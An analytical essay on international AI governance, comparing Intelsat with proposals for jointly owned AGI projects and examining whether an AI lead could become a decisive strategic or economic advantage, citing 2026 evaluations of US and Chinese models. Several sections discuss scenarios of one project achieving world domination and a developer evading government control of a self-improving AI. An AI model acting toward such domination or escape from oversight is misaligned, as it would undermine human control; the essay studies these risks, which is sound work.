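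The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out Intelsat's terms. Each member had a quota, based on forecasts of its international telephone traffic, that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. The members expected the system to cost $200 million, so the American share was $122 million and the Vatican's was $100,000.

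Members also paid for the capacity they used. Part of each charge covered running costs, and the rest went back to the owners as repayment of their capital with a return:

net payment = share of use × total charges − quota × part of the charges that repays capital

Suppose charges came to $50 million a year, of which $30 million repaid capital. West Germany would pay $1.2 million net if it accounted for 6.1 percent of use, the same as its quota, and $3.2 million if it accounted for 10 percent. Heavy users therefore paid a return to members whose share of investment exceeded their share of use.

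The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. For 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so some European members had to agree. But if members had not settled certain questions about the first satellites after 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 extra votes, so with those three countries it could overrule all of Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

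Quotas shrank as more countries joined, but the newcomers could hold no more than 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. It also began to move management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff.

### Who won the contracts

Comsat managed the system and had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread contracts among members according to their quotas only when bids were about equal. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, the American firm Hughes built the first two series of satellites and another, TRW, built the third. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton 2025) also lists Ford Aerospace as a supplier. By 1972 members other than Comsat were providing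 about 48 percent of Intelsat's capital, but only 8 percent of its spending went to companies outside the United States.

Members could use inventions from these contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat. The rule excluded rockets, much as General Electric later withheld the core of its engine from Snecma.

Consumers gained much more. Whalen reports that the price of an international call fell from over $10 a minute to less than $1, even before adjusting for inflation. Some of that fall would have happened under any owner, because satellites improved and undersea cables began to compete with them. Fibre-optic cables had taken much of Intelsat's telephone business by the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

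### Why the other members accepted American control

European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but lacked the technology. They accepted temporary terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, because both sides expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought describes this as the United States trading later influence for speed and early control.

The United States also discouraged alternatives to Intelsat. In 1965 President Johnson approved a directive against helping other countries build communications satellites unless they would follow Intelsat's rules. Washington later agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. These restrictions helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane, which later won most of the world's commercial launches. As with Galileo, depending on the United States gave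 Europeans a reason to build something they could have bought.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. It argues that Intelsat gave the United States primary control and its allies real influence, and left both better off than if the United States had acted alone. Intelsat also moved quickly because it started with a few allies and temporary rules. Governments signed the agreement two years after Congress created Comsat, and the network covered the world five years after that.

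Forethought accepts that the comparison is imperfect. AGI would matter more to armed forces, so the United States might share it only with its closest intelligence partners. The United States also depends on allies for AI chips and the machines that make them, whereas it needed no foreign technology for its satellites. This gives the allies more leverage, but Forethought points out that the 1964 talks went quickly partly because the Europeans had so little.

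Private ownership of AI companies may be a greater obstacle than governments' lack of expertise. Forethought worries mainly about the lack of expertise, which it attributes to companies doing most AI development. AT&T had little more than a plan and some experimental satellites when Congress chose a different system. Anthropic, by contrast, is worth about $1.5 trillion, and its investors would not give it up without compensation.

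A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, goes further by giving the joint project a monopoly on developing AGI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather leave AGI development to companies and encourage people around the world to buy their shares. His *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues that this would be more practical than copying Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Bostrom's plan would spread profit more widely, but not necessarily control, since shares may carry no votes, as with the Anthropic shares held by its business partners.

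### Three proposals for shared ownership

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, published the blueprint, whose 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted online in July 2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to pay for an open-weight model that stays one or two steps behind the best models.

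| | Oxford blueprint | Allied partnership | Shared open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Middle powers, without a fixed list | United States, allies in Europe and East Asia, Canada, Australia and leading companies | Middle powers, without a fixed list |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Hundreds of billions, perhaps trillions | No budget, but "probably affordable" |
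| Source of chips | Mostly American companies | Advance orders from chip makers, perhaps for their whole output of the best chips | Not specified |
| Owner of the model | Members, under terms they would negotiate | Not settled | The coalition, but anyone can keep a copy |
| Access | Guaranteed to members, probably by licence | Central servers, or copies held by licensed bodies in each country | Anyone |
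| Revenue | Shared among all members or divided by contribution | Companies make profits; no formula for governments | None from access to the model |

### Middle powers at the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models have two bad choices. They can rely on American or Chinese AI, which its owners might restrict or withdraw, or they can use less AI and fall behind. Building a model together would avoid both, and countries could split the cost of training because it does not depend on how many people use the model. If ten countries split a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $660 million. The cost of answering users' questions can't be shared in the same way because it grows with each country's use.

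The partnership would start with little computing power. By the blueprint's figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. The EU planned five "gigafactories", large data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. These would multiply the total several times but leave it well below what the United States already had.

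Skilled people might be easier to find. By the blueprint's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the count includes people like a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years, so it overstates how many the partnership could recruit. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers with high salaries and a commitment to responsible development.

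If the partnership worked, its members would gain bargaining power because Washington could not switch off their model. Their armed forces would have AI they controlled, their companies would have cheap access, and more of the research wages would stay at home. Profit is less likely, since the partnership would have to compete with richer American developers and free Chinese models.

The blueprint argues that only a model competitive with the best would free members from dependence, though the partnership would leave useful data, skills and infrastructure even if it fell short. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that middle powers could build such a model, because Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up even with almost unlimited resources.

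### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield compares the allied partnership with the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies pay for different levels of access to the technology and the contracts. The allies would begin by training one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, the partnership would buy each new generation of chips and build larger data centres, probably in the United States under American security.

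Governments would arrange for chip makers to sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, and to sell them to others a generation later. Private developers would not be banned from training frontier models, but companies that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to join.

Allies' control over the model would depend heavily on how they accessed it. If they used it through the partnership's servers, their access could be revoked as easily as a customer's access to Claude. If a licensed body in each country held a copy, it could adapt the model and keep running it during a dispute with Washington. Belfield sees local copies as an option only if they are secure, and would have inspectors check that nobody passed them on or gave them dangerous abilities.

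Allies would gain mainly security, along with some income from supplying equipment and using the model. Companies, most of them American, would get most of the profit. The United States would have the greatest access and keep most of the bargaining power.

Belfield thinks allies could press for better terms by threatening to build their own project with Dutch machines, East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and French or Scandinavian electricity. But he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would carry out this threat while they rely on the United States for defence. He ranks the allied partnership above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility.

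### A model one or two steps behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo have a more modest aim. In their theses about who will profit, they assume that developers keep competing, so the shared model would be insurance in case one developer locked in the market or a government rationed access. It would also limit what closed developers could charge.

The insurance is worth buying if

yearly cost < spending on AI × fall in price + chance of a cut-off × loss avoided

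Suppose members spend $50 billion a year on closed models, and the shared model lowers prices by 10 percent, saving them $5 billion. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance each year of losing access to closed models, and that having the shared model would then avoid a loss of $50 billion. That adds an expected benefit of $2.5 billion a year, so the project would be worthwhile at any cost below $7.5 billion a year. These numbers are invented, and the actual saving from lower prices might be much smaller because Chinese open-weight models already hold prices down for easier work.

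Users would get nearly all the gains, through lower prices and a fallback that nobody could withdraw. Members would earn no rent from the model but would gain some bargaining power, because cutting them off would do less harm. But countries that had paid nothing could download it too, so each government would have a reason to let others pay, as in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances.

One reader of their essay asked why Europe should spend public money to join a contest they expect to be unprofitable, when it could support companies that benefit from cheap American models. Supporting those companies would make sense if Europe's access to the models were secure, but the events of June 2026 showed that it was not. The man who co-wrote the European "CERN for AI" plan, who thought Chinese open models were falling further behind, no longer favoured a publicly funded attempt to compete at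 the frontier, but he thought Europe should build more computing capacity anyway.

How far a model can fall behind and still protect its users depends on the task. An older model could probably keep sorting tax returns during a dispute with Washington, but it would be much less useful to an agency defending a power grid against attackers with a better model.

### The proposals against 2026 spending

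The blueprint projects costs by extending past trends:

cost in a later year = cost in 2025 × (yearly growth)^(number of years)

The blueprint starts from $480 million for the leading training run in 2025 and multiplies by 2.4 each year, which gives $6.6 billion in 2028. For the leading computing cluster, it starts from $3 billion in 2025 and multiplies by 1.9 each year, which gives $20.6 billion. According to the blueprint, these figures cover one run and one cluster, while a leading developer may pay for several of each in a year. They also exclude the cost of running the finished model for users.

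Spending in 2026 suggests that staying at the frontier would cost much more. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September. At that rate, six months of spending would about cover the blueprint's whole $20.6 billion cluster for 2028. Some of Anthropic's spending went on serving customers, but a joint project would need to serve its members too. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a forecast that the four largest hyperscalers would invest $665 billion in 2026, enough to pay for the cluster every 11 days.

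Belfield's estimate looks more realistic. He expected a frontier data centre in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power, the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the total investment to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought a single company would be risking its future by spending that much, which was one reason for Washington to share the cost with allies. By late 2026 OpenAI had signed computing contracts worth about $730 billion without such cost-sharing. If private investors keep paying, the United States needs allied money less than Belfield assumed, though it still needs allied chips and machines.

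Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that staying close behind is affordable, noting that private AI investment in 2025 was only $12.4 billion in China, against $286 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure probably understates the cost of staying close behind. The blueprint cites an estimate of nearly $100 billion for Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in the same year.

Governments had taken only partial steps when the blueprint appeared in November 2025. The EU had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was running with 24,000 AI chips. French and British institutions were working on ways to train models across separate computing centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had included the idea of a CERN for AI in her political guidelines. None of these steps committed a group of governments to owning a frontier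 model together.

### Slow decisions, American chips and concentrated power

Joint projects often move slowly, and AI developers now replace their best models within months. Abecassis and colleagues reply that members could appoint leaders with freedom to act and limit themselves to oversight. They admit that earlier collaborations such as CERN and Airbus would need significant changes to move fast enough. Belfield's proposal would avoid deadlock by letting the United States decide after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. But he expects public purchasing to be so slow that the pilot project would have to wait for the next generation of chips. Intelsat's early speed should not reassure middle powers much, since none of them would have close to 61 percent of the votes.

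Dependence on American chips is harder to avoid. The blueprint assumes that members can keep buying them, and concedes that independence would require a separate investment in semiconductors. It argues that a partnership doesn't have to remove every dependency at once, and that very capable models could later help members improve the rest of their technology. Chips already delivered would keep working after an export ban, as the UAE's would, but Washington could refuse licences for new ones just as the partnership became a serious competitor.

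Belfield's proposal raises the greatest concern about concentrated power, because it might eventually replace about four frontier developers with one. He answers that rising costs have already concentrated AI in a few companies, and that several democratic governments would watch one another as well as the project. Congress and the courts would need strong oversight powers. But if the United States made the final decisions, its allies could restrain it mainly by threatening to leave, and that threat would weaken once the United States had the chips and the trained model.

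More participants could also make a model harder to protect. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a project with several member countries might be unable to stop its technology from spreading outside the project. Belfield would require all members to meet strict American security rules, which could slow research and deter the scientists the project needs.

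The middle-power proposals would add a developer instead of removing competitors. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's proposal would disperse control the most, since anyone could run the shared model. But its owners could not take the model back from a criminal or a hostile army. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of open-weight models once they become dangerous enough. A coalition that had promised to publish its model would then face pressure from its own members not to release it.

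## Whether a lead would last or grow

A shared model that is slightly behind the best ones protects its users only if the gap doesn't widen. Older technologies spread. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and China now makes its own jet engines, although a lack of tacit knowledge delayed it for decades. If AI spreads in the same way, whoever is ahead has to benefit from the lead quickly. But some researchers think a lead in AI could speed up the leader's further progress, so that a firm or country a few months ahead would end up too far ahead for anyone to bargain with.

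### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it chooses to. In early discussions, people imagined a single project whose AI improved itself so fast that nobody else could keep up. Critics expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many countries advanced together and copied one another.

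Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts the critics' picture and argues that one project could still win. He supposes that progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. At several points in the last 300 years, he argues, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, faster progress shortens the lead that a project needs:

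lead needed = 30 years / speed-up

At 10 times the old pace, three years would do. At 100 times, it would take less than four months.

Kokotajlo argues that a project's lead can grow even if the rest of the world combined always makes more discoveries, as long as the project keeps some of its own secret. Suppose ten projects each publish half of what they find. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year and the others make 10 each. Everyone can use the 51 published discoveries, so with its own unpublished ones the leader has 57 and each rival has 56. The leader's advantage grows by one discovery a year, although its rivals together find more than seven times as much.

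The advantage disappears if the nine rivals pool their secrets, because they would then have 96 discoveries to the leader's 57. Kokotajlo doubts they would manage it. He argues that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so a coalition would find it harder to share than trade. A coalition that succeeded would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

A lead can also shrink because secrets leak. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would leak less than a whole economy does. He put at least a 30 percent chance on a single project gaining the ability to dominate, and described his case as an argument by analogy. One step in it looks weak, because in his own scenario spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months, which would be decisive only if progress ran at least 60 times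 as fast as before.

In the comments, a reader objected that a company could not gain a decisive advantage. The reader argued that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would need a large fraction of the world's spending, so it would really be a coalition of states. If a much smaller project could win, the reader added, investors must have badly underpriced computing power. The reader agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a project needed more computing power than any one rival, not all of them combined, but he also thought a decisive advantage was much more likely with a state involved.

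Spending in 2026 gives some support to the objection that an AI company is too small to dominate the world. Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year, less than 0.04 percent of world output. A company that small could become dominant only if its models were worth vastly more than anyone was paying for them.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a 20- or 30-year lead in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

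Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts, to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and swarms of small drones would sabotage missiles.

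Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was also far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed to get the governments it wanted. Iraq is an example in both arguments, but the two wars had different aims. In 1991 the coalition wanted only to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and better weapons could do that. After 2003 the United States was trying to remake the country, and better weapons helped much less.

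Mateusz also doubts that a leader would use its advantage. The United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s, when it could see the Soviet Union catching up. This is a good argument that a leader would not try to dominate the world, but a weaker one that it would not use its lead to bargain, since a state can extract concessions without occupying another country. The claim about nuclear weapons needs the most evidence, because an attack on them has to work almost perfectly the first time. If a country has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 99 percent of them, the country can still destroy three cities.

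### RAND's model of two economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks whether an AI lead could, without conquest, make one economy so much richer than another that the second can't catch up. He calls this a decisive economic advantage. It doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage, and a country could have it without using it against anyone.

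The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or blocs. It follows four gaps between them:

- technology, meaning how productive each side's AI and other methods make a unit of labour;
- deployment, meaning how much AI labour each side's economy uses;
- hardware, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them;
- capital, meaning other productive assets such as factories.

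Sytsma expresses the gaps as logarithms, so that 0 means equality, 0.69 means twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The difference in income per person is

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

When investors respond quickly, capital flows to the more productive side until its capital advantage equals its technology advantage multiplied by its deployment advantage. Its income advantage is then the same size. For example, if the leader's technology makes labour twice as productive as the other side's and AI gives the leader twice the effective workforce, the leader becomes four times as rich as the other side.

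The leader starts with a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, the gaps drive one another. In simplified form, the yearly changes are

change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = *e* × income gap − *f* × hardware gap

The most important number is *a*. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader moves ahead, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the copying. Sytsma calls the positive case an intelligence explosion. The number *b* is how much a country learns from using AI, *c* is how much AI use rises as AI improves, and *e* is how much of an income advantage goes into hardware. The numbers *d* and *f* are how much the follower catches up in deployment and hardware, respectively. The penalty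 applies when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. Learning then depends on the hardware gap instead of the deployment gap.

### When a gap closes and when it grows

If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows by itself when *a* is positive. It can also grow when *a* is negative, provided that

*b* × *c* > −*a* × *d*

Suppose the follower would close a fifth of the technology gap and a fifth of the deployment gap each year if nothing else happened. The lead then grows if *b* × *c* is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows. In that case, the leader's customers generate experience that improves its AI, and the better AI attracts more use, faster than the follower can copy the improvements. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

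A shortage of hardware limits the flywheel, but doesn't necessarily help the follower. The leader is richer, so it can buy more of whatever is scarce. In that case the lead grows without an intelligence explosion when

*b* × *e* > −*a* × (*f* − *e*)

If *a* stays at −0.2, *f* stays at 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the lead fades when *e* is 0.05, because the left side (0.025) is smaller than the right side (0.03). If the leader doubles *e* to 0.1, the lead grows, because the left side rises to 0.05 and the right side falls to 0.02. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. Slow investment in other capital delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't generally prevent it.

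### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21 percent, the two economies moved back towards equality. In 28 percent, the lead kept growing, but the leader's income was still less than 100 times the follower's after 20 years. These leads were usually modest, and the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. In the other 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

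| Length of the head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but the lead faded close to 20 percent of the time in every group.

The 51 percent is not an estimate of how likely this is in reality. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start, and a lead always grows when *a* is positive. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. That is about 78 percent of all the simulations with an intelligence explosion, compared with about 5 percent of those without one. Anyone can therefore put in their own estimate:

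chance of a hundredfold gap = 78% × *p* + 5% × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance that *a* is positive. If *p* is 20 percent, the answer is about 20 percent instead of 51, leaving Sytsma's other ranges as they are.

The top of the range for *a* is also partly guesswork. Sytsma started from estimates that automated AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

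The simulations are more useful for comparing the routes to a large gap. A shorter essay by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some of the explosion cases took only three years. Hardware moats produced 80 of the 82 cases without an explosion. Development flywheels produced only two, because a country that keeps using more AI soon runs short of hardware.

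### When a follower can stop it

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, denial, restricts the leader's chips and supply chains to slow its research and expansion. The other, containment, uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Follower's response | Hundredfold gaps avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps avoided, without one |
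|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denying the leader chips works against a lead protected by hardware. If better AI is producing better AI, however, having fewer chips slows the process but doesn't reverse it. In those cases, even strong denial delayed a hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of such gaps if the follower began early, while its disadvantage was still small.

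Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. That seems right if there is an intelligence explosion or if the measures are weaker. But without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as well when it started somewhat later.

In 2026 China had the most reason to deny supplies to the United States, but it could withhold minerals, not advanced chips. American partners such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could restrict chips most effectively. If an American lead began to grow through hardware, these partners would be better able than China to stop it, but they would lose some of their best customers by trying.

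### What the RAND model assumes

Sytsma's strongest assumption is that AI can fully replace human labour. In the model, an economy can keep adding AI workers without running short of people to supervise them, sign documents or repair machines. AI in 2026 could not fully replace people everywhere. At the tax authority, for example, officials still have to justify each decision themselves. Sytsma also worked out a version in which AI replaces people only partly. In that version, extra AI adds less to output while human work still matters. This changes the size and timing of the income gap, but a decisive advantage remains possible.

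The model also keeps the rates of copying fixed. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy, and Sytsma notes that if copying were faster at large gaps, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. He leaves out trade in goods and services, third countries and war, and assumes that AI always does what its operators want.

The model's largest limitation for the question of who captures a lead is that it treats each economy as a single unit. It doesn't show how the gains would divide between a developer and its government, or among allies in the leading bloc. Sytsma does note that income would move from wages to the owners of AI. A country could therefore become a hundred times as rich as its rival while most of its citizens depended on redistributed taxes or their own shares for any part of the gain.

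### How large the leads were in 2026

If *a* were already positive, and large enough to matter, the best developers should be moving further ahead. The evidence on this is mixed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests both American and Chinese models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concluded that this Chinese open-weight model was about eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI treats models like students taking the same exam. It estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, so that

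odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving the same task. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own test results suggested that it was only two months behind. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but its evidence is better because it chose its tests in advance and included two that were not public. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 were nearly equal on well-known maths tests, but on CAISI's private programming test DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

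The lag appeared to shrink during the summer. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). NDTV reported that the UK AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But that study concentrated on cybersecurity, and Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the institute in *Import AI 465* as finding a larger gap on other work.

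In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking and cost 40 percent less. The headline overstated China's progress. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests, even though Moonshot had published those tests itself.

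By the autumn, reports disagreed about where the US lead over China was heading. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, a record low. Bloomberg Intelligence had put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months. He blamed export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

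These reports don't necessarily conflict. A percentage gap can shrink simply because the tests have become too easy, since no model can score above 100. A lag in months has the opposite problem and can hide a growing difference in ability:

difference in ability = months behind × points gained per month

A lead in capability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. By CAISI's scores, the best American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became twice as fast and Chinese developers stayed eight months behind, the gap would double to 920 points. The American model would then have about 200 times the Chinese model's odds of solving a given task.

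### Leads among American developers

The gaps among the best American developers look shorter. CAISI's July assessment compares Anthropic's restricted April model, Claude Mythos Preview, with three models that anyone could use.

| Test (percent) | Mythos Preview, restricted | Claude Opus 4.8, public | GPT-5.5, public | GLM-5.2, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's code | 57 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
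| Cybersecurity puzzles | 66 | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80 | 61 | 78 | 42 |
| Science problems | 83 | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| School maths competition | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, was far better than its public one at programming and cybersecurity. But OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 by about the start of May, and that model roughly matched Mythos Preview on everything tested except exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore lasted about a month at most on most tests. Both companies were much further ahead of Z.ai on the harder tests.

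CAISI ran these tests with some safeguards off, so ordinary customers could not use all the cybersecurity ability it measured. The results also leave out any models that developers had not shown to outsiders. That matters for Kokotajlo's argument because a project that hoards its discoveries would look weaker in public than it is. Mythos Preview shows that a developer can hold back a much stronger model, though Anthropic did announce that one.

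China's position also depends less on any one company than America's does. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns near the top. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each had the strongest Chinese model at some point in 2026. A Chinese firm's lead over its domestic rivals is therefore short, but the country keeps its place when that firm falls behind.

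### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two ways the AI competition between the United States and China could go. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and limits distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the government leaves these gaps open, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China then gains by using AI faster at home and by selling cheaper models and data centres abroad.

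Anthropic's reasoning combines two of Sytsma's routes. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments, which produce better methods. As AI does more of the research, each model also helps build the next one. According to an analysis the company cites, Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls became stricter.

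Anthropic has an interest in this, because it competes with cheap Chinese models and recommends measures that would weaken their developers. Its figures on chips are still worth taking seriously, because others can check the production they describe. However, Alina Polyakova of the Center for European Policy Analysis cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for computing by 2028. She judges that the United States leads in capability and capital, and China in cost and industrial capacity.

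The leads researchers measured in 2026 were closer to the second scenario, in which China gains because its models are good enough and cheap. The country with the best model therefore doesn't necessarily gain the most in that scenario.

The paper also treats the United States and its allies as a single side, "democracies", that wins or loses together. The June directive, issued four weeks later, treated allies like any other foreigners. Under those rules, a two-year lead would have belonged to the United States, and allies would have shared in it only with the US government's permission.

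### What each outcome means for firm, nation and alliance

If rivals keep catching up within months, developers can charge extra only for the hardest work, and only until the next release. Users in every country get most of the value. Chip suppliers profit as long as developers keep buying hardware to compete. The United States can still cut an ally off, but the ally can switch to a model a few months older, so the threat is weaker and allies have little reason to accept strict conditions for access.

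A steady lead of one or two years would help developers more, though competition among the American ones could still push prices down. It would help the US government most, because its power to ration the best models would become much more valuable. An agency that lost access to them would have no equal substitute for up to two years. Allies would keep some leverage, because American developers would need new chips for every generation of models.

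A lead that grew through hardware would favour whoever owns the data centres, chip factories and power supply. Many of these owners are outside the United States, so an alliance could claim a large share of the income. This route is slow, so the alliance would also have years to negotiate. But the United States could use the same years to build its own factories. TSMC's first Arizona plant took much less time than the 14.5 years a hardware moat typically took in Sytsma's simulations.

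If AI began to improve itself quickly, its developer would gain first. The developer might earn more by using its best model for research than by selling it, so its revenue would no longer show how far ahead it was. It would probably not keep control for long, because the US government can stop a developer by sending it a letter. The developer could keep control only if officials didn't understand what it had, or if it had become too powerful for them to act against.

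Allies would be in the weakest position. By the time they noticed a fivefold gap in income, withholding chips would rarely stop it, and the chips they had already delivered would keep working. They might receive protection, as they do under the American nuclear guarantee, and cheap services, but on Washington's terms. They would do better to agree on their share of the gains beforehand, while the United States still needed their equipment. Even a signed agreement might not hold, as Britain found with the Quebec Agreement.
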